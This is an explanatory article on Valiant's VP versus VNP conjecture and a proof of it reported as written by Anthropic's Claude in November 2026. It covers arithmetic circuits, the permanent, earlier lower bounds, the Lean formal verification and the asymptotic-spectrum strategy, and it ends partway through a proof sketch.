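# How Anthropic's Claude Proved VP ≠ VNP: The Argument of the November 2026 Paper

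## What are VP, VNP and the permanent?

VP and VNP are two classes of polynomials that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1979 as algebraic counterparts of P and NP, the classes behind the best-known open problem in computing. Roughly, VP contains the polynomials that take a moderate number of additions and multiplications to compute, and VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The most studied member of VNP is the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant of a matrix except that every sign is a plus. Valiant conjectured that the two classes differ, which over most number systems means that the permanent can't be computed efficiently with additions and multiplications. The conjecture stayed open until 23 November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released a proof written by one of its Claude models and checked by Lean, a program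 that verifies formal proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the field's most important result of the year, "for now".

### Arithmetic circuits

An arithmetic circuit builds a polynomial step by step from variables and constants. Each step adds or multiplies two variables, constants or earlier results. The circuit can be drawn as a diagram of nodes, called gates, connected by arrows without loops. Each gate either holds a variable or a constant, or is labeled + or × and receives exactly two arrows. Subtraction needs no separate gate, because a circuit can multiply by −1 and then add.

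The size of a circuit is the number of its + and × gates. This is the convention in *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (Bürgisser, 2024), a survey of the field that grew out of Valiant's paper. Other papers, including *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2026), also count the input nodes, which at most roughly doubles the size and makes no difference here.

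A circuit with four gates can compute (x + y)⁸, which has nine terms when multiplied out. The first gate adds x and y, and each of the other three squares the result before it. Four gates are enough because each squaring gate uses the same earlier result twice. An arithmetic formula is a circuit in which every result feeds only one later gate, and a formula that multiplies eight separate copies of x + y needs 15 gates. For a single variable, Bürgisser states that computing x^d takes d − 1 gates with a formula but only on the order of log d gates with a circuit.

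The constants come from a fixed field, a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication, and division by anything except 0. A circuit can use any constant in the field without having to compute it, so over the real numbers it can use π as readily as 1. Its output must match the target polynomial in every coefficient. Over the field with only the elements 0 and 1, for example, x² and x take the same values everywhere but are different polynomials, so a circuit that computes one does not compute the other.

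### The determinant and the permanent

Both polynomials start from a square matrix with n rows and n columns. Pick one entry from each row so that no two of them share a column, multiply the n entries together, and add up the products over all possible picks. Each pick corresponds to a permutation σ of the numbers 1 to n, where σ(i) is the column chosen in row i. If a(i,j) is the entry in row i and column j, the permanent is

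per(A) = Σ a(1,σ(1)) · a(2,σ(2)) · … · a(n,σ(n)), summed over all permutations σ.

The determinant adds up the same products as the permanent, but puts a minus sign on those whose permutation takes an odd number of swaps. For the matrix with rows 1 2 and 3 4, the products are 1·4 and 2·3, so the determinant is 4 − 6 = −2 and the permanent is 4 + 6 = 10. For a matrix with rows a b c, d e f and g h i, the permanent is aei + bfg + cdh + ceg + bdi + afh, and the determinant has minus signs on the last three terms.

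If the entry in row i and column j of a matrix is 1 when worker i can do job j and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do.

Computing either quantity directly from its definition is impractical, because the number of products is n factorial, which has 33 digits when n = 30. The determinant has a well-known shortcut. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can turn all the entries below the diagonal into zeros and then multiply the diagonal entries. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows 1 2 and 0 −2, and the determinant is still −2. But the same step changes the permanent from 10 to −2, so the shortcut does not work for the permanent.

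This method, Gaussian elimination, takes on the order of n³ steps, but some of them are divisions, which arithmetic circuits do not have. Volker Strassen found a general way to remove divisions, and Bürgisser notes that it yields a circuit of size about n⁵ for the determinant. In 1984 Stuart Berkowitz found a better method, which never divides. It computes the characteristic polynomial of A, which is the determinant of tI − A, where I is the identity matrix. The constant term of this polynomial is the determinant of A up to sign. The method splits A into its top-left entry a, the rest R of the first row, the rest C of the first column, and the remaining block M. It then forms the list 1, −a, −RC, −RMC, −RM²C and so on, up to n + 1 terms. Multiplying this list by the coefficients of M's characteristic polynomial, as in multiplying two polynomials, and keeping the first n + 1 coefficients gives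 the coefficients of A's characteristic polynomial. M has one fewer row and column than A, so repeating the step eventually reduces the matrix to a single number.

In the example, a = 1, R = 2, C = 3 and M = 4. The list is 1, −1, −6, and M's characteristic polynomial t − 4 has the coefficients 1, −4. The product begins 1, −5, −2, so the characteristic polynomial of A is t² − 5t − 2, and its constant term −2 is the determinant. The computation uses only additions and multiplications. For an n × n matrix, the circuit has size on the order of n⁴ over any field.

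Nobody has found a comparably fast method for the permanent. The fastest known algebraic methods are based on a formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963. It starts with the product of the row sums, which in the example is (1 + 2)(3 + 4) = 21. This includes the two wanted products, 4 and 6, but also 1·3 and 2·4, which each use one column twice. Deleting the first column and multiplying the row sums again gives 2·4 = 8, and deleting only the second column gives 1·3 = 3. Subtracting both from 21 leaves 10, the permanent. In general, Ryser's formula calculates such a product for every set of columns that could be deleted, adding it if the set has an even number of columns and subtracting it if the number is odd. There are 2ⁿ such sets and each takes about n² operations, so the total is about n²·2ⁿ. Ignoring constant factors, a 30 × 30 determinant takes 810,000 operations by Berkowitz's method,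 and a 30 × 30 permanent takes about 970 billion by Ryser's.

### The two classes

Efficiency in Valiant's theory depends on how circuit size grows, so the theory deals with infinite families of polynomials f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, such as the permanents of matrices of every size. A family belongs to VP if the number of variables of fₙ, its degree, and the size of its smallest circuit all grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The determinant is in VP by Berkowitz's method.

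The degree condition excludes some polynomials that have very small circuits. For example, squaring x n times produces x to the power 2ⁿ with n gates, but the degree is exponential in n. The definition also requires only that a small circuit exist for each n. The circuits for different n may be unrelated, and there need not be a procedure for finding them. A proof that a family lies outside VP therefore has to rule out every small circuit, however odd or hard to find.

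VNP adds one operation, a sum over all settings of some of the variables to 0 or 1. A family fₙ belongs to VNP if there is a family gₙ in VP with

fₙ(x) = Σ gₙ(x, e), summed over all e in {0,1}ᵐ,

where x stands for the variables of fₙ, e for m further variables, and m grows at most polynomially in n. The sum has 2ᵐ terms. Each term is easy, and the open question was whether a cleverly arranged computation can always avoid going through all of them. VP lies inside VNP, because a family in VP needs no variables e at all.

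Ryser's formula puts the permanent in VNP almost at once. Use one 0/1 variable per column, with eⱼ = 1 meaning that column j is deleted. The factor 1 − eⱼ then switches the column off, and the factor 1 − 2eⱼ, which is 1 or −1, supplies the sign. So the permanent is the sum, over all e in {0,1}ⁿ, of

(1 − 2e₁) · … · (1 − 2eₙ) · [the product over all rows i of (1 − e₁)x(i,1) + … + (1 − eₙ)x(i,n)].

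The expression under the sum has degree 3n and a circuit whose size is a small multiple of n², so it is in VP. For the 2 × 2 example, its four values are 21, −8, −3 and 0. Valiant's criterion is a more general way to show that a family is in VNP. It applies when each polynomial is a sum of products of distinct variables, all with coefficient 1, and a fast algorithm can decide which products occur.

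The name VNP suggests NP, the class of problems where the task is to decide whether some e passes an efficient test. But polynomials in VNP are sums over all e, and summing is closer to counting the solutions than to deciding whether one exists. Bürgisser calls the name a bit unfortunate for that reason.

### Why one polynomial decides the question

A polynomial f is a projection of a polynomial g if replacing each variable of g with a variable or a constant gives f. For example, x² + y is a projection of the 2 × 2 permanent, because the matrix with rows (x, y) and (1, x) has permanent x·x + y·1. A family in VNP is VNP-complete if, for every family in VNP, there is a function t that grows at most polynomially such that the nth member of that family is a projection of the t(n)th member of the complete one.

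Suppose that a complete family, such as the permanent, had circuits of size mᶜ for m × m matrices. The nth member of any other family in VNP can be obtained from the permanent of a t(n) × t(n) matrix by substituting variables and constants for the entries. This substitution adds no gates, so the nth member has a circuit of size at most t(n)ᶜ, which is polynomial in n because t(n) is. Every family in VNP would then be in VP. If the permanent has no circuits of polynomial size, it is in VNP but not in VP, and the classes differ. So VP = VNP exactly when the permanent has circuits of polynomial size.

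Valiant proved that the permanent is VNP-complete over every field in which 1 + 1 is not 0. This is surprising because substitution is such a weak way of turning one problem into another. The proof starts from the fact that VNP stays the same if each gₙ must have a small formula, which cannot reuse intermediate results. Valiant then showed that if g has a formula of size less than s, the sum of g(x, e) over all e is a projection of the permanent of a 6s × 6s matrix.

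The construction treats that matrix as a network in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight of an arrow from point i to point j. Each permutation then corresponds to a way of covering all the points with separate closed loops, and the permanent is the sum of the weights of all such coverings. Valiant couples two arrows with a gadget of three extra points, so that coverings using exactly one of the two arrows cancel and only those using both or neither contribute to the sum. These couplings make every occurrence of a summation variable in the formula take the same value, 0 or 1. Some of the arrows inside the gadget have weight ½ or −½.

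The determinant is complete for VBP, a class contained in VP, but nobody knows whether it is complete for VP itself.

### Characteristic 2 and the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial

The characteristic of a field is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0, or 0 if no number of them does. The real and complex numbers have characteristic 0, and the two-element field has characteristic 2 because 1 + 1 = 0 in that field.

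In characteristic 2, −1 and 1 are the same number, so the minus signs in the determinant disappear and the determinant equals the permanent. (In the example, −2 and 10 are both even, so both become 0.) Berkowitz's circuits therefore compute the permanent too, which puts it in VP. Valiant's completeness proof fails here because it uses the entry ½, and dividing by 2 would mean dividing by 0. The conjecture still makes sense over these fields, but the permanent can't be used to decide it.

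The usual replacement is the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. A Hamiltonian cycle in a network is a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Take n points with an arrow from each point to every other, and let x(i,j) be the variable on the arrow from i to j. The polynomial is the sum, over all Hamiltonian cycles, of the product of the variables along the cycle. With three points there are two round trips, one in each direction, and the polynomial is

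x(1,2)·x(2,3)·x(3,1) + x(1,3)·x(3,2)·x(2,1).

These are two of the six terms of the 3 × 3 permanent. The other four come from permutations that leave at least one point where it is, which breaks the trip into several loops. For n points, the permanent has n! terms, and the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial contains only the (n − 1)! that form a single loop.

An algorithm can quickly test whether a set of arrows forms a single round trip, so Valiant's criterion puts the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial in VNP. Meena Mahajan's survey, *Algebraic Complexity Classes* (2013), lists it among the polynomials whose hardness proofs use no constants other than −1, 0 and 1. Those constants exist in every field, so the polynomial is VNP-complete over every field, including those of characteristic 2.

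### Valiant's conjecture and the bounds before November 2026

Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP over every field. Bürgisser proved in 2000 that the answer for a given field depends only on its characteristic, so there is one case for characteristic 0 and one for each prime number. Outside characteristic 2, the conjecture is equivalent to the permanent having no circuits of polynomial size. To prove this, it is enough to show a lower bound on circuit size that grows faster than every fixed power of n, such as n to the power log n, which grows far more slowly than an exponential. *Exponential lower bound via exponential sums* (2026) notes that VP and VNP could differ even if every polynomial in VNP had circuits of less than exponential size.

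The lower bounds that people could prove for unrestricted circuits were far below this. Counting inputs gives an easy one. The permanent depends on all n² entries of the matrix and each gate combines only two inputs, so a circuit needs at least n² − 1 gates.

Strassen in 1973, and Walter Baur and Strassen in 1983, found the first argument that goes beyond counting inputs. It applies to a sum of powers such as x₁^d + … + x_N^d, and runs as follows:

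1. Given a circuit for a polynomial with L gates, one can compute all its first partial derivatives together with at most 3L multiplications. This is Baur and Strassen's contribution.
2. The derivatives of the sum of powers are, up to a constant, the powers of degree d − 1 of the single variables. Over the complex numbers, setting each of them equal to a typical nonzero number gives (d − 1)^N solutions.
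3. A circuit with q multiplications describes the same solutions by q quadratic equations, and by Bézout's theorem such a system has at most 2^q isolated solutions.
4. So 3L is at least N·log₂(d − 1), and the number of gates grows at least like N log d.

For decades this was the strongest kind of bound known for general circuits, though it is only slightly larger than the number of variables. It did not cover the permanent, because Step 2 needs derivatives that all vanish together only at the origin, and those of the permanent vanish together on a much larger set. As late as 2024, Bürgisser wrote that nobody knew how to prove a bound of order n² log n for the determinant or the permanent.

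The best known lower bound for the permanent itself improved in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a collection of results by an internal model, included a bound of order n² log log n over the complex numbers. The proof substitutes expressions for the matrix entries to turn the permanent into a polynomial that still has on the order of n² variables but whose derivatives vanish together only on a small set. The Baur–Strassen argument then applies. The improvement is tiny, since with the constants in the theorem the new bound exceeds n² only once n exceeds 2 to the power 2¹⁴⁷.

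The best lower bounds for formulas were higher, since a formula must recompute any result it uses more than once. The classical bound for the permanent was of order n³. OpenAI raised it to n⁴/log n, and *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, a paper from Anthropic, proves the same bound over every field of characteristic 0. All of these bounds are at most fixed powers of n, so they are compatible with VP = VNP. OpenAI also proved, days after the Claude paper, that arithmetic circuits for matrix multiplication cannot beat the exponent of 2.25 it had reached in October, as Bill Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026).

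Lower bounds that grow faster than every power of n were known only for restricted circuits. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that circuits that cannot subtract need exponential size to compute the permanent. Ran Raz later proved a bound of order n to the power log n for formulas whose structure guarantees that every intermediate result has degree at most 1 in each variable. The strongest result of this kind before 2026 is for constant-depth circuits. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. In a constant-depth circuit, this length stays fixed as n grows, and each gate may take any number of inputs to compensate.

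In 2021 Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved the first superpolynomial lower bound for constant-depth circuits without further restrictions. Their polynomial is one entry of the product of d matrices of size n × n, whose entries are all distinct variables. As Garlík and colleagues state the theorem, if d is at most (log n)/100 and the field has characteristic 0 or greater than d, then every circuit that computes this polynomial with at most Δ multiplication gates on any path has size at least n to the power d^ε, where ε is a positive number that depends only on Δ. For fixed Δ, letting d grow with n makes the exponent grow without limit, so the bound exceeds every fixed power of n. Michael Forbes extended the theorem to all fields in 2024. The polynomial is a projection of the permanent of a matrix of polynomial size, so the permanent has no constant-depth circuits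 of polynomial size either. At depth three, in characteristic 0, the bound for the permanent is n to a power of order √(log n).

The theorem was a breakthrough, but it does not separate VP from VNP, because its lower bound holds for polynomials both inside and outside VP. The product of matrices is hard to compute at constant depth, but it is in VP because circuits with more depth can efficiently multiply the matrices one after another. The determinant is also hard at constant depth and easy without the restriction. Valiant, Skyum, Berkowitz and Rackoff proved that any family in VP has polynomial-size circuits of depth about (log n)², so a proof of the conjecture had to cover circuits whose depth grows at least that fast. In October 2025, *Recent Advances in Debordering Methods* still described lower bounds against general circuits as a major open challenge.

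## What does the Claude paper prove?

The Claude paper, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", separates the two classes by proving a lower bound on the number of gates that any circuit for the permanent must have. As Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports it, the main theorem comes to this:

There is a constant c > 0 such that, for all sufficiently large m, every arithmetic circuit that computes the permanent of an m × m matrix has more than m^(c(log m)^(1/3)) gates.

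The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the bound holds over every field of characteristic other than 2. The paper proves the same bound for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over every field, including those of characteristic 2.

The constant c comes first in the statement, so the same c has to work for every sufficiently large m. If c could vary with m, one could choose c = 1/(log m)^(1/3), and the bound would shrink to m, which is less than the m² − 1 gates one gets by counting inputs. "Sufficiently large" means that the bound holds for every m above some threshold. VP ≠ VNP would follow even if the size of the smallest circuits only exceeded each fixed power of m at infinitely many values of m.

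### How fast the bound grows

With logarithms to base 2, m equals 2^(log m), so the bound has a second form:

m^(c(log m)^(1/3)) = 2^(log m · c(log m)^(1/3)) = 2^(c(log m)^(4/3)).

Fortnow uses the second form in Computational Complexity. Natural logarithms would change c by about 13 percent and leave the rest as it is. (OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which makes its bound somewhat weaker.)

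Suppose the permanent had circuits with at most m^k gates for some fixed k. The theorem contradicts this once c(log m)^(1/3) exceeds k, which happens when m > 2^((k/c)³). So no fixed k works, and the permanent is not in VP. But the m needed for a contradiction grows very fast with k. If c were 1, the bound would pass m³ at m = 2^27, m^10 at m = 2^1000, and m^100 at m = 2^1,000,000.

The table compares the bound with the main factor in the cost of Ryser's formula, which is 2^m.

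| m | Lower bound as a power of m | Lower bound as a power of 2 | Main factor in Ryser's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 = 256 | m^(2c) | 2^(16c) | 2^256 |
| 2^27, about 134 million | m^(3c) | 2^(81c) | 2^134,217,728 |
| 2^64 | m^(4c) | 2^(256c) | 2^(2^64) |
| 2^1000 | m^(10c) | 2^(10,000c) | 2^(2^1000) |

For matrices of any practical size, the theorem probably doesn't improve on the easy bounds. With c = 1/10, for example, its bound would stay below m² until m reached 2^8000. The theorem matters because of the kind of growth it establishes.

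The theorem's lower bound is still far below the best known upper bound, which Aaronson puts at about 2^m. The theorem doesn't rule out circuits of quasi-polynomial size, such as 2^((log m)²) gates, which would be far smaller than any that Ryser's formula gives.

The new bound is still much larger than earlier lower bounds. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), published the same month, gives t log t as the record for general circuits, where t is the number of variables. The permanent has t = m² variables, so the new bound in terms of t is 2^(c′(log t)^(4/3)), with c′ about 0.4c. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge considers the advance far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

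### Which fields, and which polynomial

The lower bound for the permanent excludes fields of characteristic 2, where the permanent equals the determinant and so has small circuits. It holds over every other field, finite or infinite.

The bound for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial covers characteristic 2 as well, which justifies the paper's title. One could even get a bound for the permanent from it:

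1. Outside characteristic 2, the permanent is VNP-complete, so the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial on m points is a projection of the permanent of an M × M matrix, where M is at most m^a for some fixed a and all large m.
2. A circuit for that permanent with S gates therefore gives a circuit for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial with at most S gates, so S is greater than 2^(c(log m)^(4/3)).
3. Since log m is at least (log M)/a, S is greater than 2^(c″(log M)^(4/3)), where c″ is c divided by a^(4/3).

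Changing the polynomial reduces the exponent by a constant factor. With a = 2, c″ is about 0.4c. The power 4/3 stays the same, so a bound of this form does not depend much on which complete polynomial one starts from.

### Circuits that only approximate

The paper's lower bound also covers approximating circuits, as Faisal reports. An approximating circuit may use constants that depend on a parameter ε, including constants such as 1/ε. It approximates a polynomial f if its output equals f plus terms that all contain a positive power of ε, so that the output tends to f as ε tends to 0. For example,

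((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε) = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3,

and the right-hand side tends to x²y. One can't simply put ε = 0 at the start, because the left-hand side would then be 0 divided by 0. One has to expand and cancel first. This also explains what "tends to" means over a finite field, where no number is close to another: after the cancellation, one drops every term that still contains ε. (The example needs a field of characteristic other than 3, because it divides by 3.)

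Limits can be cheaper than exact computation, and x²y already shows this if one counts cubes instead of gates. The expression on the left combines two cubes of linear expressions. Over the complex numbers, no exact combination of two such cubes equals x²y. Any multiples can go inside the cubes, so the combination has the form a³ + b³, which factors as

(a + b)(a + ωb)(a + ω²b),

where ω is a cube root of 1 other than 1 itself. Up to constant multiples, these three factors are either all different or all the same. But x²y has the factor x twice and the factor y once. So an exact formula needs a third cube, as in

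x²y = ((x + y)³ − (x − y)³ − 2y³)/6.

In this small case, it is easy to recover the exact result from the approximation. If C(ε) is the output of the approximating circuit, then C(1) + C(−1)/3 − C(2)/3 is exactly x²y, because the terms with ε and ε² cancel. This takes three copies of the circuit. In general, if the highest power of ε in the output is q, the same method takes q + 1 copies, provided that the field has enough elements. That is manageable when q is moderate. But a circuit can produce ε^(2^s) with s repeated squarings, so q can be exponential in the number of gates, and the exact circuit would then be exponentially larger than the approximating one.

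A bound for approximating circuits is the stronger theorem. Every ordinary circuit is an approximating circuit that doesn't use ε, so the bound for ordinary circuits follows. A bound for ordinary circuits alone would leave open whether polynomials with small circuits could come arbitrarily close to the permanent, even though none of them equals it. The Claude paper rules this out too.

### Who found and wrote the proof

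Anthropic published the paper on GitHub at 21:43 UTC on 23 November 2026, based on the Beijing time given in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The author line is "Claude · Anthropic", with no person's name. According to Anthropic, an internal research model of Claude discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the formal proof in Lean, and Anthropic researchers helped improve the presentation. The bibliography has more than a hundred entries, the oldest of which is a 1918 paper by Hardy and Ramanujan. One of the newest is a manuscript from OpenAI, which released its own proof less than four hours after Anthropic published.

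### The Lean proof

The formal proof consists of 324 files with about 73,000 lines of Lean. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a kind of specification, and a proof is an object that meets it. People and AI models usually don't write these objects out directly, but write commands that search for the steps and assemble the object. Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, then checks each step of the finished object against fixed logical rules, regardless of how the object was produced. If Claude had made a mistake in an inequality anywhere in the proof, the object would not meet its specification and the kernel would reject it.

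The kernel accepts axioms, which are statements that a file declares true without proof. An ordinary Lean proof may use three standard ones. A file could also declare a false axiom and derive anything from it, but a reader can list every axiom that a theorem depends on with one command and spot any that were added. The list also shows any use of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Faisal reports that the repository's automated tests re-check the Claude proof with a second checker. This guards against errors in the kernel. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let a false statement through. A checker with separately written code is unlikely to have the same bug.

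There are several such programs. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented one written in Lean itself, which he called the first complete alternative to Lean 4's C++ kernel. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the C++ kernel. Another, nanoda, is written in Rust and checks Mathlib almost twice as fast as Lean's kernel. Asked why in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, Chris Bailey answered that it only has to do this one thing.

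A second check also helps against tampering. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from those meant to mislead. It also names an option that turns off the kernel's check. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, tried this option on a "proof" that 2 + 2 = 5. The file built successfully, but nanoda and a tool that replays the stored proof through the kernel both rejected the proof.

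Aaronson judges that the Lean files certify the VP ≠ VNP proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand. That seems right for the reasoning, but the theorem in the files still has to be compared with the theorem in the paper, and that comparison depends on the definitions.

### Comparing the formal statement with the paper's

To state the theorem in Lean, one has to define circuits, and it is natural to write a circuit as a numbered list. Each entry is a variable, a constant from the field, or a + or × together with the numbers of two earlier entries. For x²y the list could be:

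1. x
2. y
3. entry 1 × entry 1
4. entry 3 × entry 2

Entries can refer only to earlier entries, which rules out loops, and several later entries can use the same result. The circuit's size is the number of + and × entries, here two. A recursive definition assigns a polynomial to each entry, and the circuit computes the polynomial of its last entry. Two polynomials must count as equal only when all their coefficients match, not just all their values.

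For VP, one can express polynomial growth by a single number k such that, for every n, the three quantities in the definition are all at most n^k + k. (The extra k handles small n.) VNP adds the sum over 0/1 values to the definition of VP. Stating the lower bound requires neither class, only the definitions of a circuit, its size and the permanent, plus the condition that 2 ≠ 0 in the field, which excludes characteristic 2.

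A slip in the definitions can make a theorem false or too easy to prove. In an example from Xena, a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Such a slip does little harm, since no proof of the statement will pass. A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Sonny left the condition "at least 2" out of a definition of prime numbers and then proved that 1 is prime, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof.

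For a lower bound on circuits, the slips to look for are those that shrink the set of circuits or lower the bound:

| Slip in the formal statement | What the theorem would then establish |
|---|---|
| Each entry can feed only one later entry | A bound for formulas, which are weaker than circuits |
| Circuits may use only the constants −1, 0 and 1 | Nothing about circuits that use ½ or π |
| The exponent 1/3 is a division of whole numbers | Only m^c gates, which is easy with c = 1 |
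| VP limits the degree but VNP does not | A trivial separation, since x^(2^n) has n gates but too high a degree for VP |

The slip with 1/3 is easy to make because Lean by default treats such an exponent as a whole number and rounds 1/3 down to 0. The author has to mark it as a real number. A reader should also look for extra assumptions in front of the theorem. If two of them contradict each other, the theorem is true but applies to nothing.

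The comparison takes less time when more of the mathematics is already in Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have checked. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, Xena counts about 5,600 lines of definitions needed just to state the theorem. VP ≠ VNP should need far fewer, because Mathlib already has polynomials in many variables, matrices and permutations, and the definition of a circuit is short.

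The theorem is also easier to formalize because it is about circuits rather than computers. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) why classes such as P are awkward to formalize. A Lean proof has to show that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can combine a few strings bit by bit in polynomial time, which proofs on paper take for granted. That argument is long and complicated, whereas arithmetic circuits only require counting entries in a list.

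In Anthropic's release, Faisal reports, AI readers compared the formal statement with the paper. Others can repeat the comparison without reading all 73,000 lines. A tool called Comparator, available through Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, takes a short file with the definitions and the statement, where "sorry" can stand in for the proof, and a second file with the full proof. According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a successful run guarantees that the full proof establishes the same statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel. A mathematician who trusts these programs then needs to read only the short file.

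## How does the proof split into two cases?

The Claude proof uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to split the problem into two cases. According to Fortnow in Computational Complexity, a rank argument settles one case and a diagonalization settles the other. A rank argument turns polynomials into matrices and compares their ranks. A diagonalization constructs an object that differs from everything a given class of computations can produce.

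Two blog posts describe the strategy, Fortnow's in one sentence and Aaronson's in a short, tentative paragraph. The split relies on the theory of asymptotic spectra, which Strassen developed between 1986 and 1991 to study fast matrix multiplication. It gives a criterion for when large powers of one object can be obtained from large powers of another. Wigderson and Zuiddam (2025) have written a self-contained survey of the theory.

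### Objects that one can add, multiply and compare

Matrices are the simplest example, though the theory uses unusual versions of the three operations:

- The sum of A and B is a larger matrix that has A and B as blocks on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- The product, called the Kronecker product, replaces each entry a of A with the block a·B, so a 2 × 2 matrix times a 3 × 3 matrix is a 6 × 6 matrix.
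- A ≤ B means that A = UBV for some matrices U and V. In other words, one can produce A by taking linear combinations of the rows and columns of B.

The n × n identity matrix represents the number n. The sum of the identity matrices of sizes 2 and 3 is the identity matrix of size 5, and their product is the identity matrix of size 6.

A semiring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that follow the usual rules of arithmetic, including a 0 and a 1. It need not have subtraction or division. (For matrices, A + B and B + A arrange the blocks differently, but each is ≤ the other, so they count as equal in the theory.) Adding 1 to itself repeatedly gives a copy of the natural numbers inside the semiring.

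A preorder is a relation ≤ such that a ≤ a always holds, and a ≤ b and b ≤ c together give a ≤ c. It may leave some pairs incomparable. Strassen's theory needs a preorder that is compatible with the arithmetic in three ways:

1. If a ≤ b and c ≤ d, then a + c ≤ b + d and ac ≤ bd.
2. The natural numbers keep their usual order.
3. For every a, and every b other than 0, there is a natural number r with a ≤ r·b.

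The third condition means that enough copies of any nonzero object dominate any other object.

### Comparing large powers

The asymptotic preorder is a more generous comparison. Write a ≲ b if there are natural numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on such that

a^N ≤ x_N · b^N for every N,

where x_N grows subexponentially, meaning that its Nth root tends to 1. The functions N⁵ and 2^√N qualify, but 1.01^N doesn't. So b^N may come with extra copies, as long as their number becomes negligible when one spreads it over the N factors.

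This comparison can hold when the ordinary one fails. A small example comes from the 1956 work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on communication without errors. Suppose a channel can transmit the symbols 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a receiver may confuse neighboring symbols, where 4 and 0 also count as neighbors. At most two symbols, such as 0 and 2, can be used together without risk of confusion. Combining those two gives four safe two-symbol words, but a different choice gives five: 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. For any two of these words, the receiver can tell the symbols apart in at least one position.

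Channels also form a semiring. Multiplying two channels means sending a symbol through each, adding them means choosing one of the two for each transmission, and the number n is a channel with n symbols that are never confused. If C is the five-symbol channel, n ≤ C^N means there are n safe words of length N. The maximum for length 3 is 10, so 11 ≤ C³ is false. But there are 5 safe words of length 2, and combining three of them gives 5³ = 125 safe words of length 6. This is more than 11² = 121, so 11² ≤ (C³)². The same construction works for longer words, and 11 ≲ C³ holds with x_N = 2 for every N.

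### The asymptotic spectrum and the duality theorem

A spectral point is a function φ that assigns a nonnegative real number to every element of the semiring and respects both the arithmetic and the order:

- φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1
- φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b)
- φ(ab) = φ(a)·φ(b)
- if a ≤ b, then φ(a) ≤ φ(b)

The asymptotic spectrum is the set of all spectral points. If a^N ≤ x_N · b^N, then applying a spectral point φ gives φ(a)^N ≤ x_N · φ(b)^N. Taking Nth roots and letting N grow removes x_N, leaving φ(a) ≤ φ(b). So a single spectral point with φ(a) > φ(b) proves that a ≲ b is false.

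Strassen's duality theorem adds the converse:

a ≲ b if and only if φ(a) ≤ φ(b) for every spectral point φ.

So whenever a ≲ b fails, some spectral point shows it.

For matrices, the only spectral point is the rank, so A ≲ B means that the rank of A is at most the rank of B. To see why, note that a matrix of rank r and the r × r identity matrix are each ≤ the other, because row and column operations turn one into the other, up to rows and columns of zeros. Every spectral point therefore gives both the same value, which must be r because the identity matrix is 1 + 1 + … + 1 with r terms. For example, the matrix with rows 1 2 and 2 4 is a column times a row, so every spectral point assigns it the value 1.

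For channels, László Lovász found a spectral point in 1979, before Strassen's theory existed. It gives the five-symbol channel the value √5, so there can be at most (√5)^N safe words of length N, which is 5 for N = 2 and 125 for N = 6. The construction above reaches this limit at every even length.

### A sketch of the proof

Suppose that a ≲ b fails and b is not 0. The goal is a spectral point φ with φ(a) > φ(b).

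1. **Find a gap.** For some natural number k, even k·a ≲ k·b + 1 fails. To see this, choose r with 1 ≤ r·b. If there were no such k, then k·a ≲ (k + r)·b would hold for every k. One could then exchange the factors of a^N one at a time, going from a^N to (1 + r)·b·a^(N−1), then to (1 + 2r)·b²·a^(N−2), and finally to (1 + rN)·b^N. Since 1 + rN grows only linearly, a ≲ b would hold after all.
2. **Add the opposite comparison.** Write A for k·a and B for k·b + 1. Define a new preorder in which s is below t if s + cA ≲ t + cB for some c in the semiring. It keeps all the old comparisons (take c = 0) and puts B below A (take c = 1). The one danger is that it might also put some number m + 1 below m. Then m + 1 + cA ≲ m + cB would hold for some c. An exchange argument like the one in Step 1 lets one cancel m, so cA ≲ cB, and c can't be 0. Exchanging factors again gives cA^N ≲ cB^N for every N. By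 the third condition on preorders, removing c costs only a constant factor, so A ≲ B, which contradicts Step 1.
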